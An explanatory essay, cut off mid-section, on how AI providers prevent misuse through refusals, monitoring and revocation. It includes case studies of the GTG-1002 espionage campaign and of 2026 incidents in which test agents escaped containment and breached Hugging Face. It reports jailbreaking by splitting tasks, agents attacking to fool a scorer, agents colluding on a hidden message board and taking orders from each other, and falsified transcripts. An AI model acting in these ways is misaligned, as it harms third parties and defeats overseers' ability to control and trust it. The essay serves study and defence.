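# Preventing misuse of AI agents run by a provider and of AI tools in human hands

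## What a provider can refuse, watch and switch off

Preventing AI misuse means stopping people from using AI to cause harm, or at least making it harder and limiting the damage. Much of this work falls to the companies that run the best-known systems. Every request to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini goes to its provider's computers, so the provider can refuse the request, review the customer's activity, and close the account.

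Companies developed these measures for chatbots, which produced text that a person then had to act on. Many AI systems now also take actions themselves. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a survey from August 2026, users can easily get AI agents that control a browser or a whole computer, often with broad access to private files and email. People need less skill and time when an agent acts for them, but the company may also see more of what is going on and can stop the agent halfway. It is not obvious in advance which effect is larger.

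### Terms

Misuse is the use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm, on purpose or recklessly. A man who has a chatbot write texts to a pensioner, posing as a grandson who urgently needs money, misuses it on purpose. Someone who tells an agent to get concert tickets by any means, and does not care whose account it breaks into, misuses it recklessly. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) count only intentional use, leaving out accidents and incompetence. They also acknowledge that people disagree about what is harmful, which makes "misuse" a political word. Recklessness seems worth including once AI systems can take actions, because a person can then cause harm without specifying it. Plain malfunction is not misuse, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers it separately from malicious use.

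A provider is a company that runs a model (the trained program that produces the answers) on its own servers and gives others access to it. OpenAI, for example, is the provider of ChatGPT. When a scammer uses ChatGPT, their messages go to OpenAI's servers, the model runs there, and only text comes back.

A model can refuse a request itself, or a filter around it can. *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GovAI overview by Ben Clifford, describes the usual techniques: developers train the model further on examples of requests it should decline, put hidden instructions before every conversation, and filter what goes in and what comes out. The filter is often a classifier, a separate program that scores text as harmful or harmless and can block or flag it. Refusals sometimes block harmless requests. Anderljung and Hazell report that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 turned down "Joe Biden announcing his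 campaign, wearing a funny hat" as a possible breach of its content policy. Users also find wordings that get past refusals, known as jailbreaks, for instance by switching to another language or presenting the request as a scene in a play. Clifford reports that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 and cut rule-breaking answers by 82 per cent, yet someone jailbroke the model within 24 hours. Those figures are old and concern a model several generations back, but users still find wordings that get past filters.

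Monitoring means that the provider reviews use, by machine or by staff, as it happens or afterward. If one account triggers the filter ten times in an afternoon, always with messages posing as somebody's grandson, a program can flag the pattern, which no single message would reveal, and an employee can read the log. Clifford notes that monitoring reduces privacy, and suggests that companies can learn a good deal from reports on broad patterns without reading individual conversations. Anderljung and Hazell add that monitoring works best when users do not know its details, as with speed cameras. They are probably right, but this secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well a company's monitoring works.

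Revocation means ending a user's access or switching off a service for everyone. A scammer whose account is closed still has the messages he already copied.

### Acting or advising, hosted or downloaded

Arguments about AI misuse often run together two distinctions that have little to do with each other.

In advisory use, the AI gives information, plans or text, and a person acts on it. In agentic use, the AI acts through software tools, with little step-by-step direction. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers both by defining misuse safeguards as technical measures that keep users from eliciting harmful information or harmful actions.

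The other distinction is where the model runs. A hosted model runs only on its provider's servers, so every request passes through the provider. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer. Both kinds of model can give advice or take actions.

| | The AI advises, a person acts | The AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosted model** | A chatbot on a company's website drafts a complaint, which the user prints and posts | An agent works through a user's inbox overnight, answering mail and paying bills |
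| **Model on the user's own machine** | A downloaded model explains a chemistry problem on a laptop with no internet connection | A downloaded model, wired to a mail program, writes and sends messages unattended |

"Centrally governed autonomous AI", which people sometimes offer as the alternative to AI in private hands, is only one of the four, an agent on a hosted model. The provider's control depends on where the model runs. A hosted agent may operate the user's own laptop, but the model that chooses each click runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can stop the job at any step. A provider has no such control over a downloaded model. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

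The line between advising and acting is less sharp than it appears in the table. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, the range of actions open to it, and how far it pursues goals. They also describe how a user can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent. The user asks what to do to reach a goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened, and asks again. A short program can run that loop without the user. So whether a model is advisory depends on how it is used, and a provider that sells only answers may still be supplying part of an agent.

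### From capability to harm

Anderljung and Hazell break down how misuse causes harm into steps they call the Misuse Chain. The person misusing AI first needs certain capabilities, and AI is rarely the only one. A scammer, for example, needs phone numbers and a bank account that can receive the money, as well as convincing text. The misuse then reaches its victims by some route and harms them. Responses follow, such as prosecution, compensation and changes to the rules.

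People can intervene at any step of a misuse. A provider's refusal takes away a capability. A phone company that blocks a scammer's messages, or a bank that holds up an odd transfer, limits the harm, and a court can punish the scammer. Monitoring is harder to classify. It happens while the person is still using the model, but much of its value comes later, because a log of who asked for what helps the police find the culprit. Anderljung and Hazell call this amending the misuse, because the provider changes it so that later measures work better but does not prevent it.

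Misuse can depend more on non-AI capabilities than on the model. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules and normally penalises toxicity, and reversed the penalty by swapping a 1 and a 0. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than known nerve agents. They had built the program from public data and software, so no provider could refuse them access or switch it off. But someone would still have to make the chemicals to poison anyone, and Anderljung and Hazell think that checks on the companies that synthesise chemicals probably do more good here than limits on the software.

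Nearly every intervention also blocks some legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. In a shorter account, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, they argue that the earlier in the chain one intervenes, the less targeted the measure tends to be. A ban on any text about violence stops some threats and a great many crime novels. A court that punishes the person who sent the threat leaves the novelists alone. To decide whether a measure is worth it, they multiply two ratios:

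Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses the measure catches ÷ share of legitimate uses it catches) × (average effect on a misuse it catches ÷ average effect on a use it catches)

(In their prose they define targetedness as the inverse, value lost over harm prevented, but their formula and the rest of their argument only work with the ratio used here.) The product is the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a measure prevents more harm than it loses in value when the product is above 1.

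As an invented example, suppose a provider handles a million requests, of which 1,000 are misuse, and the average misuse does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. The Value Ratio is then about 0.1. If a filter blocks 90 per cent of the misuses and 5 per cent of everything else, and each block prevents all of a request's harm or loses all of its value, the Targetedness Ratio is 18. The product of the two ratios is 1.8, so the filter is worth having, even though about 98 of every 100 requests it blocks are innocent. But if half of the people whose misuse it blocks get the same help from another model, the average effect on misuse halves, the product falls to 0.9, and the filter does more harm than good.

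A refusal is only as useful as the uplift it denies, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with the other means available. Those other means include open-weight models, which are improving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* puts them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability, and developers cannot safeguard them in the same way. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner concludes that restrictions on the leading models mainly give defenders time. She calls this time an adaptation buffer, a period in which defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

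The formula's answer also depends on how severe the misuse is. If the average misuse did a million times as much harm as an ordinary request does good, the same filter would be worth having even if it blocked half of all legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell accept limits on capability, blunt as they are, where the potential harm is very large, where later measures work poorly, or where somebody finds a targeted way to apply the limits. They draw a comparison with nuclear weapons, which states try to keep others from getting at all because defence against them is poor.

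Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts with tests on proxies for dangerous tasks. A model that does badly on them probably cannot do serious harm, so the developer has little to block. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer has to train it to refuse dangerous requests, suppress those capabilities, or allow access only for vetted groups and purposes. Vetting improves the Targetedness Ratio because it lets the hospital's security team in and keeps most strangers out.

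Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a question about the most effective ways to hack a particular network. It may come from a criminal or from a professional looking for weak points, and the provider sees the same words in either case. When an agent does the work, the provider can also see which network it is probing, what it does once inside, and whether it starts copying files. That should make it easier to tell the two apart and to intervene closer to the harm. But agents also let people carry out attacks they could not have completed with advice alone, which raises both the number of misuses and the average damage.

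### Tools in human hands, or agents on a company's servers

Some people think the answer is to build fewer autonomous systems. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants governments to prevent it, partly through legal caps on the computing power that goes into AI. He wants what he calls Tool AI instead, which can be very capable but lacks at least one of the three. His chapter *Engineering the future* sets two conditions for human control. People must stay centrally involved and keep the key decisions, and any system that acts on its own must come with a guarantee limiting what it can do, including a justified numerical estimate of the chance of failure. He worries mainly that people will lose control of AGI and that whoever owns it will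 gather too much power. He expects smarter-than-human systems to absorb power rather than grant it to their builders.

The objection is that a tool available to everyone is also available to people who want to hurt others. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the provider of Claude, has raised this concern. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* reports that he cited the Aum Shinrikyo sect, which killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and suggested that a "genius in everyone's pocket" would remove a barrier to such attacks. On this view, it is safer to keep the capability in agents that run on a company's servers, where staff can watch and stop them.

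Aguirre writes that a malicious person with enough money could already try to hire a team of chemists to make a new weapon, but would struggle to find them and persuade them to do something so plainly illegal. AI, he writes, could offer "high capability plus high loyalty" to a very broad range of people. He proposes strict limits on which powerful models anyone may release for download, because users can usually remove the safety measures. He concedes that there is an "acute tension" between spreading the technology widely and keeping it safe.

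That concession answers much of the objection, because it puts his strongest tools on a provider's servers. By "human hands" Aguirre means that people make the decisions, not that everyone owns a copy of the tool. A provider can refuse, monitor and ban users of a hosted adviser just as it can users of a hosted agent. The objection applies fully only to powerful tools that run on the user's own machine, and it applies equally to agents that run there. Hosted agents still have a narrower advantage, because their provider can see the work in progress and halt it, whereas the provider of an adviser sees the questions but not what the user does next.

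An agent carries out the goals of whoever instructs it. Hired chemists might walk out or call the police, but an agent stops only if the provider has trained it to refuse or is watching closely enough to step in. Safety therefore depends on the provider's attention and good faith. Providers and governments could also misuse AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) lists both misuse by small actors with biological or cyber weapons and misuse by large ones, up to AI-enabled global totalitarianism. Central control helps against a lone poisoner but could make things worse if the people in control are the danger.

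Removing an AI's agency does not by itself prevent misuse either. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals of its own. They offer it as protection against humans losing control of AI, and say that preventing misuse takes further measures. A user could still ask it for help with bioweapons, explosives or election propaganda, or run it in a loop that turns it into an agent. They propose having a second copy of the system estimate the chance that a question or an answer leads to harm, and withholding the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The checker would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks. This is still a form of refusal, and it works only where somebody keeps the checker running, which in practice is likely to be a provider. Bengio and colleagues add that no technical fix is enough without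 laws, regulation and treaties.

The general arguments therefore leave a good deal unsettled, and much depends on what happens in particular episodes. Five questions help distinguish those episodes.

- Who set the goal? The goal-setter is the person or body whose instructions decide what an agent tries to achieve. It may be a user, the provider or somebody who has hijacked the agent, and sometimes the agent does things that none of them asked for.
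- What could the provider see? With a hosted adviser it could see the questions and answers, with a hosted agent most of the steps as well, and with a downloaded model nothing.
- When did the provider act? A refusal comes before the harm and a halt can come in the middle of it. A ban often comes weeks after the requests that prompted it.
- What did revocation take back? It can end access and stop a running agent. It cannot recover files the user has saved or anything the user has learned.
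- What did the user do next? A banned user may give up, open another account, go to a rival provider, download a model or carry on by hand.

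## An espionage campaign run by AI agents: GTG-1002, 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming agent, which can run commands and operate other software as well as write code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the users were spies who had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they got into a handful. It named the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its term for people it finds abusing AI) and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking.

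Anthropic believes the campaign was the first documented large cyberattack that an AI carried out mostly without people. All of the AI's work went through the provider's servers, so the case is a fair test of what a provider can do when someone with harmful intent directs an agent it hosts.

### Who did what

The operators built a program that split each attack into small jobs, passed them to several copies of Claude, collected the results and chose the next job. After a person named a target, Claude surveyed its systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, gathered passwords, moved further into the network and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It kept written records so that the work could resume after a break, and it attacked several targets at once.

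People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from surveying a target to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what data to take. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

| Stage | Claude's part | The operator's part |
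|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and getting in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes, reviewing the findings and approving the break-in |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes, reviewing the results and approving what to take |

Pairing the low ends of the two ranges, and then the high ends, gives two or three minutes of the operator's time for every hour that Claude worked. That is a smaller share than the 10 to 20 per cent that Anthropic attributes to people overall, presumably because the larger figure includes choosing targets and starting campaigns.

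The group relied mostly on open-source tools that security testers commonly use, and its custom programming went into connecting them to Claude. Anthropic concludes that less experienced and less wealthy groups could now attempt attacks on this scale.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up, such as passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that turned out to be public information. The operators had to check its results, which must have used up some of the time they had saved.

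### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic saw the work itself because the spies used Claude as an agent, and the model needed the result of each step to choose the next. If the spies had only asked Claude for advice, Anthropic would have seen questions about networks and perhaps some code, but not what the spies did with the advice.

The pace of the operation showed that it was automated. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. (Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second in its shorter post, then corrected the figure the next day.) The traffic also pointed to automation, because Claude took in large amounts of data and produced comparatively little text, as one would expect if it was reading stolen files and not explaining things to a person.

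Hackers had only recently begun to rely on AI agents this heavily. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that in March 2025 hackers were still copying and pasting from chatbot conversations. In a case Anthropic investigated in June, the attackers used its agent but directed the work closely.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators hid their purpose from it and split the attack into smaller tasks. Each task looked legitimate, since companies pay people to scan their networks and test their passwords. Whether a model refuses depends on what it can tell from the request and its context, and the operators gave Claude false context.

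Monitoring had more evidence to work with because it could cover the whole run of activity. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. It gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took, but the group had got into several organisations by then.

Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and working with the authorities. That is quick for an investigation, but if a break-in takes one to four hours, an account that Anthropic had not yet found could have gone through the sequence dozens of times in that period. Anthropic had to identify a job before it could halt it, and a hasty decision might cut off a real security tester in the middle of work to protect a hospital.

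Anthropic has since tried to make some of this judgement earlier. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that its most capable models now have safeguards that block prohibited activity, such as mass data theft, when the request arrives. Security professionals who need help with work that attackers also do can apply through a verification programme. These safeguards still have the original problem that a malicious request can look harmless, so Anthropic is also developing ways to detect patterns typical of agents, such as long chains of steps without human input.

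### What the bans left in place

The bans ended the group's access to Claude through those accounts but did not recover any stolen data. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude created a new user account inside the victim's system so that the operators could return later, which they could do without Claude. Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed its access to victims' systems on to other teams for longer operations. Claude's notes, which listed systems, passwords and progress, would have made the handover easier. The operators presumably kept their framework and could try connecting it to another company's model.

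Anthropic could, however, warn the organisations the agent had attacked. It knew which ones they were and much of what the agent had done there, and with that information an organisation can change its passwords and look for accounts that should not exist. A provider whose AI only gives advice can seldom send such warnings, because a hacker who asks how to get into a certain kind of server has no reason to say whose it is. In this case the warnings seem to me the clearest benefit of the agent running on a provider's servers, though they came after the break-ins.

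### How far to trust the account

Nearly everything known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, and several security researchers were sceptical of its announcement. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Daniel Card dismissed it as marketing and that Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses, that let other defenders check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who doubted that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". He asked why the models gave the attackers what they wanted 90 per cent of the time.

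Tentler's question seems to rest on a misreading of the 80 to 90 per cent figure, which is Claude's share of the work and doesn't measure how often it complied or succeeded. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions among about 30 targets, and it admits that Claude invented results.

Beaumont's complaint is harder to answer. Anthropic estimated Claude's share from the timing and volume of requests, and nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation. The company also has a commercial interest, since the same report urges security teams to adopt AI for defence. But the report is awkward advertising, because it discloses that Claude helped break into government agencies.

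Later evidence has made it harder to doubt that agents can do this sort of work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further cases and does list indicators for several of them. One group in it took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests' devices, a method Microsoft had described separately in July. Microsoft's account gives some independent support for the attacks, but not for how much of the work the AI did.

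Anthropic also sees only its own service, so it can't directly check its view that GTG-1002 "likely reflects consistent patterns" across the leading models, though it is plausible. If a group uses Claude for one stage of an attack and a rival's model for the next, each provider sees only its own stage. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing such information. Axios reports that he meant channels between companies as well as to the government.

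### The same method in other hands

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or possible effects. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second.

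GTG-1002 received a risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used the same number, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because its agent chained ordinary techniques together with little human input, which the catalogue has no entry for. Claude also missed this when deciding what to refuse, because it judged the steps one by one.

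Most of the 832 accounts used AI differently. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that 560 of them, about two thirds, had it help write malware, while only 54 used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. Guru and colleagues found that 80 per cent used Claude Code, so a person can evidently have an agent and still use it mainly to prepare tools, which is closer to advisory use. Risk scores did not differ significantly between people who only chatted and people with coding agents, even though the scoring gives extra points for agentic tools.

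The rise from 33 to 56 per cent needs careful interpretation. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail about them, Claude itself graded the attackers' skill, and the company acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the increase. The sample also excludes accounts that nobody caught.

The September 2026 report describes the most notable cases Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some involving biology and weapons. In its cyber cases, Anthropic found GTG-1002's way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. Anyone can now download frameworks that provide much of the same tooling.

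- A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the one known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software recognised its malware, its agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer did.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted roughly 50 organisations. It had 13 agents gathering public military and government material on a schedule, with no one supervising.
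- A single French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics, and built a search engine in which people could look up supporters of a political movement by name.
- Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, took data on about 200 of one software company's customers. Agents did nearly all the work.

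None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. People still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic cautions that autonomy and harm are "separate axes". Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

The ShinyHunters case also shows a weakness in banning accounts. Companies that build Claude into their own software use an access key, a secret code that identifies them so that their account can be charged. The criminals stole keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they broke into. The French activist used only stolen keys for a month, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with that of the keys'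 owners. Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying but failing to reach an unreleased Claude model.

Someone who steals an API key gets free computing, and their activity appears under the customer's name. If the provider cancels the key, the customer's own product may stop working, and the thief moves on to another key. The provider therefore has to recognize from a change in activity that someone else is using a customer's key, which is harder than spotting a new account used only for attacks.

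### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to find out who is using agents and for what: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Anthropic relied on measures resembling the last two. Agent identifiers would also inform people outside the provider.

In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's activity as it happens and can step in. The provider need not store anything, which matters to business customers who do not want a record of their work on someone else's computers. But the software can only catch what it recognises at the time. Chan and colleagues think it works best for enforcing clear rules, such as limits on which tools an agent may use or how much one customer may do, and for catching plainly abnormal activity. They suggest that a provider could pause an unusually consequential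 action until the user confirms it. That would help a customer whose agent was doing something the customer did not intend, but it would not have stopped GTG-1002, because the operators would have confirmed the actions.

Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs, and investigators use them to find out what happened and who was responsible. To recognise an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking jobs, investigators need to combine logs from several agents and see how the work fits together. Anthropic almost certainly needed records of some kind to reconstruct the campaign. Chan and colleagues note that some providers let business customers opt out of logging, and that Google kept logs for only 72 hours under such an arrangement. A ten-day investigation would have had few records to use under those terms.

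An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output that shows recipients an agent is involved, and possibly which one. It can be as simple as an extra line in a request to a website. Chan and colleagues would let it carry an "agent card" with further details, including the user, the provider, and the agent's goal and permissions. A service could then turn away agents without the right credentials, or report a badly behaved one to a regulator, who could ask the provider to investigate it or shut it down.

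During the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic could see the agent's work, while each target could see only the traffic on its own network. If every request from Claude had carried an identifier, a target could have blocked the requests or sent the identifier to Anthropic and asked about the agent. If three companies on different continents had complained about the same user, Anthropic might have recognised a campaign sooner. Outside tips do help Anthropic find misuse. In its September report, it credits a tip from a group of investigators with first leading it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

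But the attackers could probably have removed the label. GTG-1002 ran Claude Code on its own machine, so the commands that reached the targets came from there and not from Anthropic's servers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that hostile users may easily remove watermarks, a related kind of label for images and text. A bank that offers its services to agents can refuse requests without an identifier, but an attacker can exploit a server's security flaw without one. Identifiers would therefore probably have done little against a state-backed espionage group, though they might catch careless users and make it easier to trace fraud through ordinary services. If the attackers used a stolen key, the label would name the wrong customer, though a complaint might alert that customer to the theft.

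All three measures reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues note that as agents take over what people used to do, information about agents becomes information about their users. Agents may also be easier to watch than people, since so much of their activity runs through a few companies, and a government or a provider could abuse that. The researchers recommend collecting data in proportion to the risk and giving investigators only the detail they need. Anthropic could identify GTG-1002's victims because it can see its customers' agents at work, including agents doing harmless tasks such as sorting email.

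Tracing an agent back to its user helps most when the user chose the target. Users chose the targets in the GTG-1002 campaign, but no user asked for the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

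## AI agents that attacked without being told to: Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that AI agents had broken into part of the company's systems over a weekend and reached some internal data and several passwords and keys used by its services. The company did not know which model the agents ran on. It thought somebody had either jailbroken a hosted model or used an unrestricted open-weight one. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

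OpenAI owned the models, ran the test and kept the logs. Unlike Anthropic with GTG-1002, it had no hostile users to look for, so this case shows how much control a provider has over agents when no user is trying to deceive it.

### How a test became an attack

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 hacking exercises. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied instead on cutting the agents off from the internet. Agents got around that barrier on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and downloaded four private collections of code. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, but an experimental model that only OpenAI's researchers used carried out most of the attack.

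OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Two staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not set up. About 700 of them joined the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

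Many of these agents had exercises that could not be solved. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not help them. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that the agents were looking for the answers. METR's account is better supported because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, although they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they call often unreliable.

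Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote that it was "clearly unethical" and took no part. Another hesitated, then went ahead when another agent messaged it to go and gave it six minutes. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. OpenAI had set the original goal of passing the test, but by then some agents were taking instructions from each other.

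### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI did not intend the attack, so it counts as misuse only if the company was reckless. Whether it was reckless depends on what its staff knew beforehand, and they knew a fair amount.

In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were taking the same hacking test and also using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked an internal system offline, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They closed the route and cut off the agents' access, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the managers responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the board or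 see its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have prompted an earlier response. Recklessness is at least arguable, though whether a court would find it is a question of liability law.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in with its own monitoring. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. Two days later an alert went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking its own research systems. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible partly because they had gone on to attack OpenAI and partly because Hugging Face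 had kept good records.

Hugging Face first tried to use hosted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The attacking agents ran without classifiers because their provider had turned them off.

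### A record and a reader

OpenAI had a detailed record of what its agents did, including much of the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. This record could prevent harm only if a person or a program read it while the agents were running, understood it and had the authority to stop the run. In June staff read enough to know what the agents were doing and left them running. In July OpenAI had software that could have read the agents' reasoning and alerted staff. It already used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests.

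OpenAI says that the current version of its monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it probably makes the monitors look better than they are, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve how well they catch this kind of behaviour. They might miss another group of agents that did something nobody had thought to look for. The record may also be wrong in places, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

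Two other cases took longer to come to light.

| Case | When the agents acted | When the provider knew | When it told those affected or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |

In the Hugging Face case, the delay was 7 to 9 days, and OpenAI had already heard about the break-in from the victim. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to discover what its agent had done and another 30 days to tell the government.

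Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines was refused certain data. It then entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission and copied non-public statistics and internal files. The government believes that the agent reached no personal data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, when it was already early morning on 19 June in Canberra.

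OpenAI found the breach only when it searched billions of past runs. It then emailed an address for public tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents that the government tabled in parliament, staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The first 54 days passed because nobody had read the record, and another 30 days passed after somebody had read it.

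In the third case, reported in Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* explains that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests and left them connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment. Google and Meta each traced an incident to the same kind of mistake as Anthropic's. In Meta's case, a model broke into another company's systems during a test that an outside firm had set up.

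These delays were not unusual. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents by mid-October, and that most were from May or June but were identified or published months later. In one, an agent spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI did not find out until September. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that about 50 petabytes of data were under review and that the Hugging Face incident was the most severe so far.

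Monitoring models in real time seems to help. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another unauthorised access. This is one case, and it rests on the company's own account, but 48 hours is far shorter than the 84 days for Medicare.

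OpenAI now also requires staff to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff knew that the activity was real but saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required them to pause it if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

### What a provider can halt

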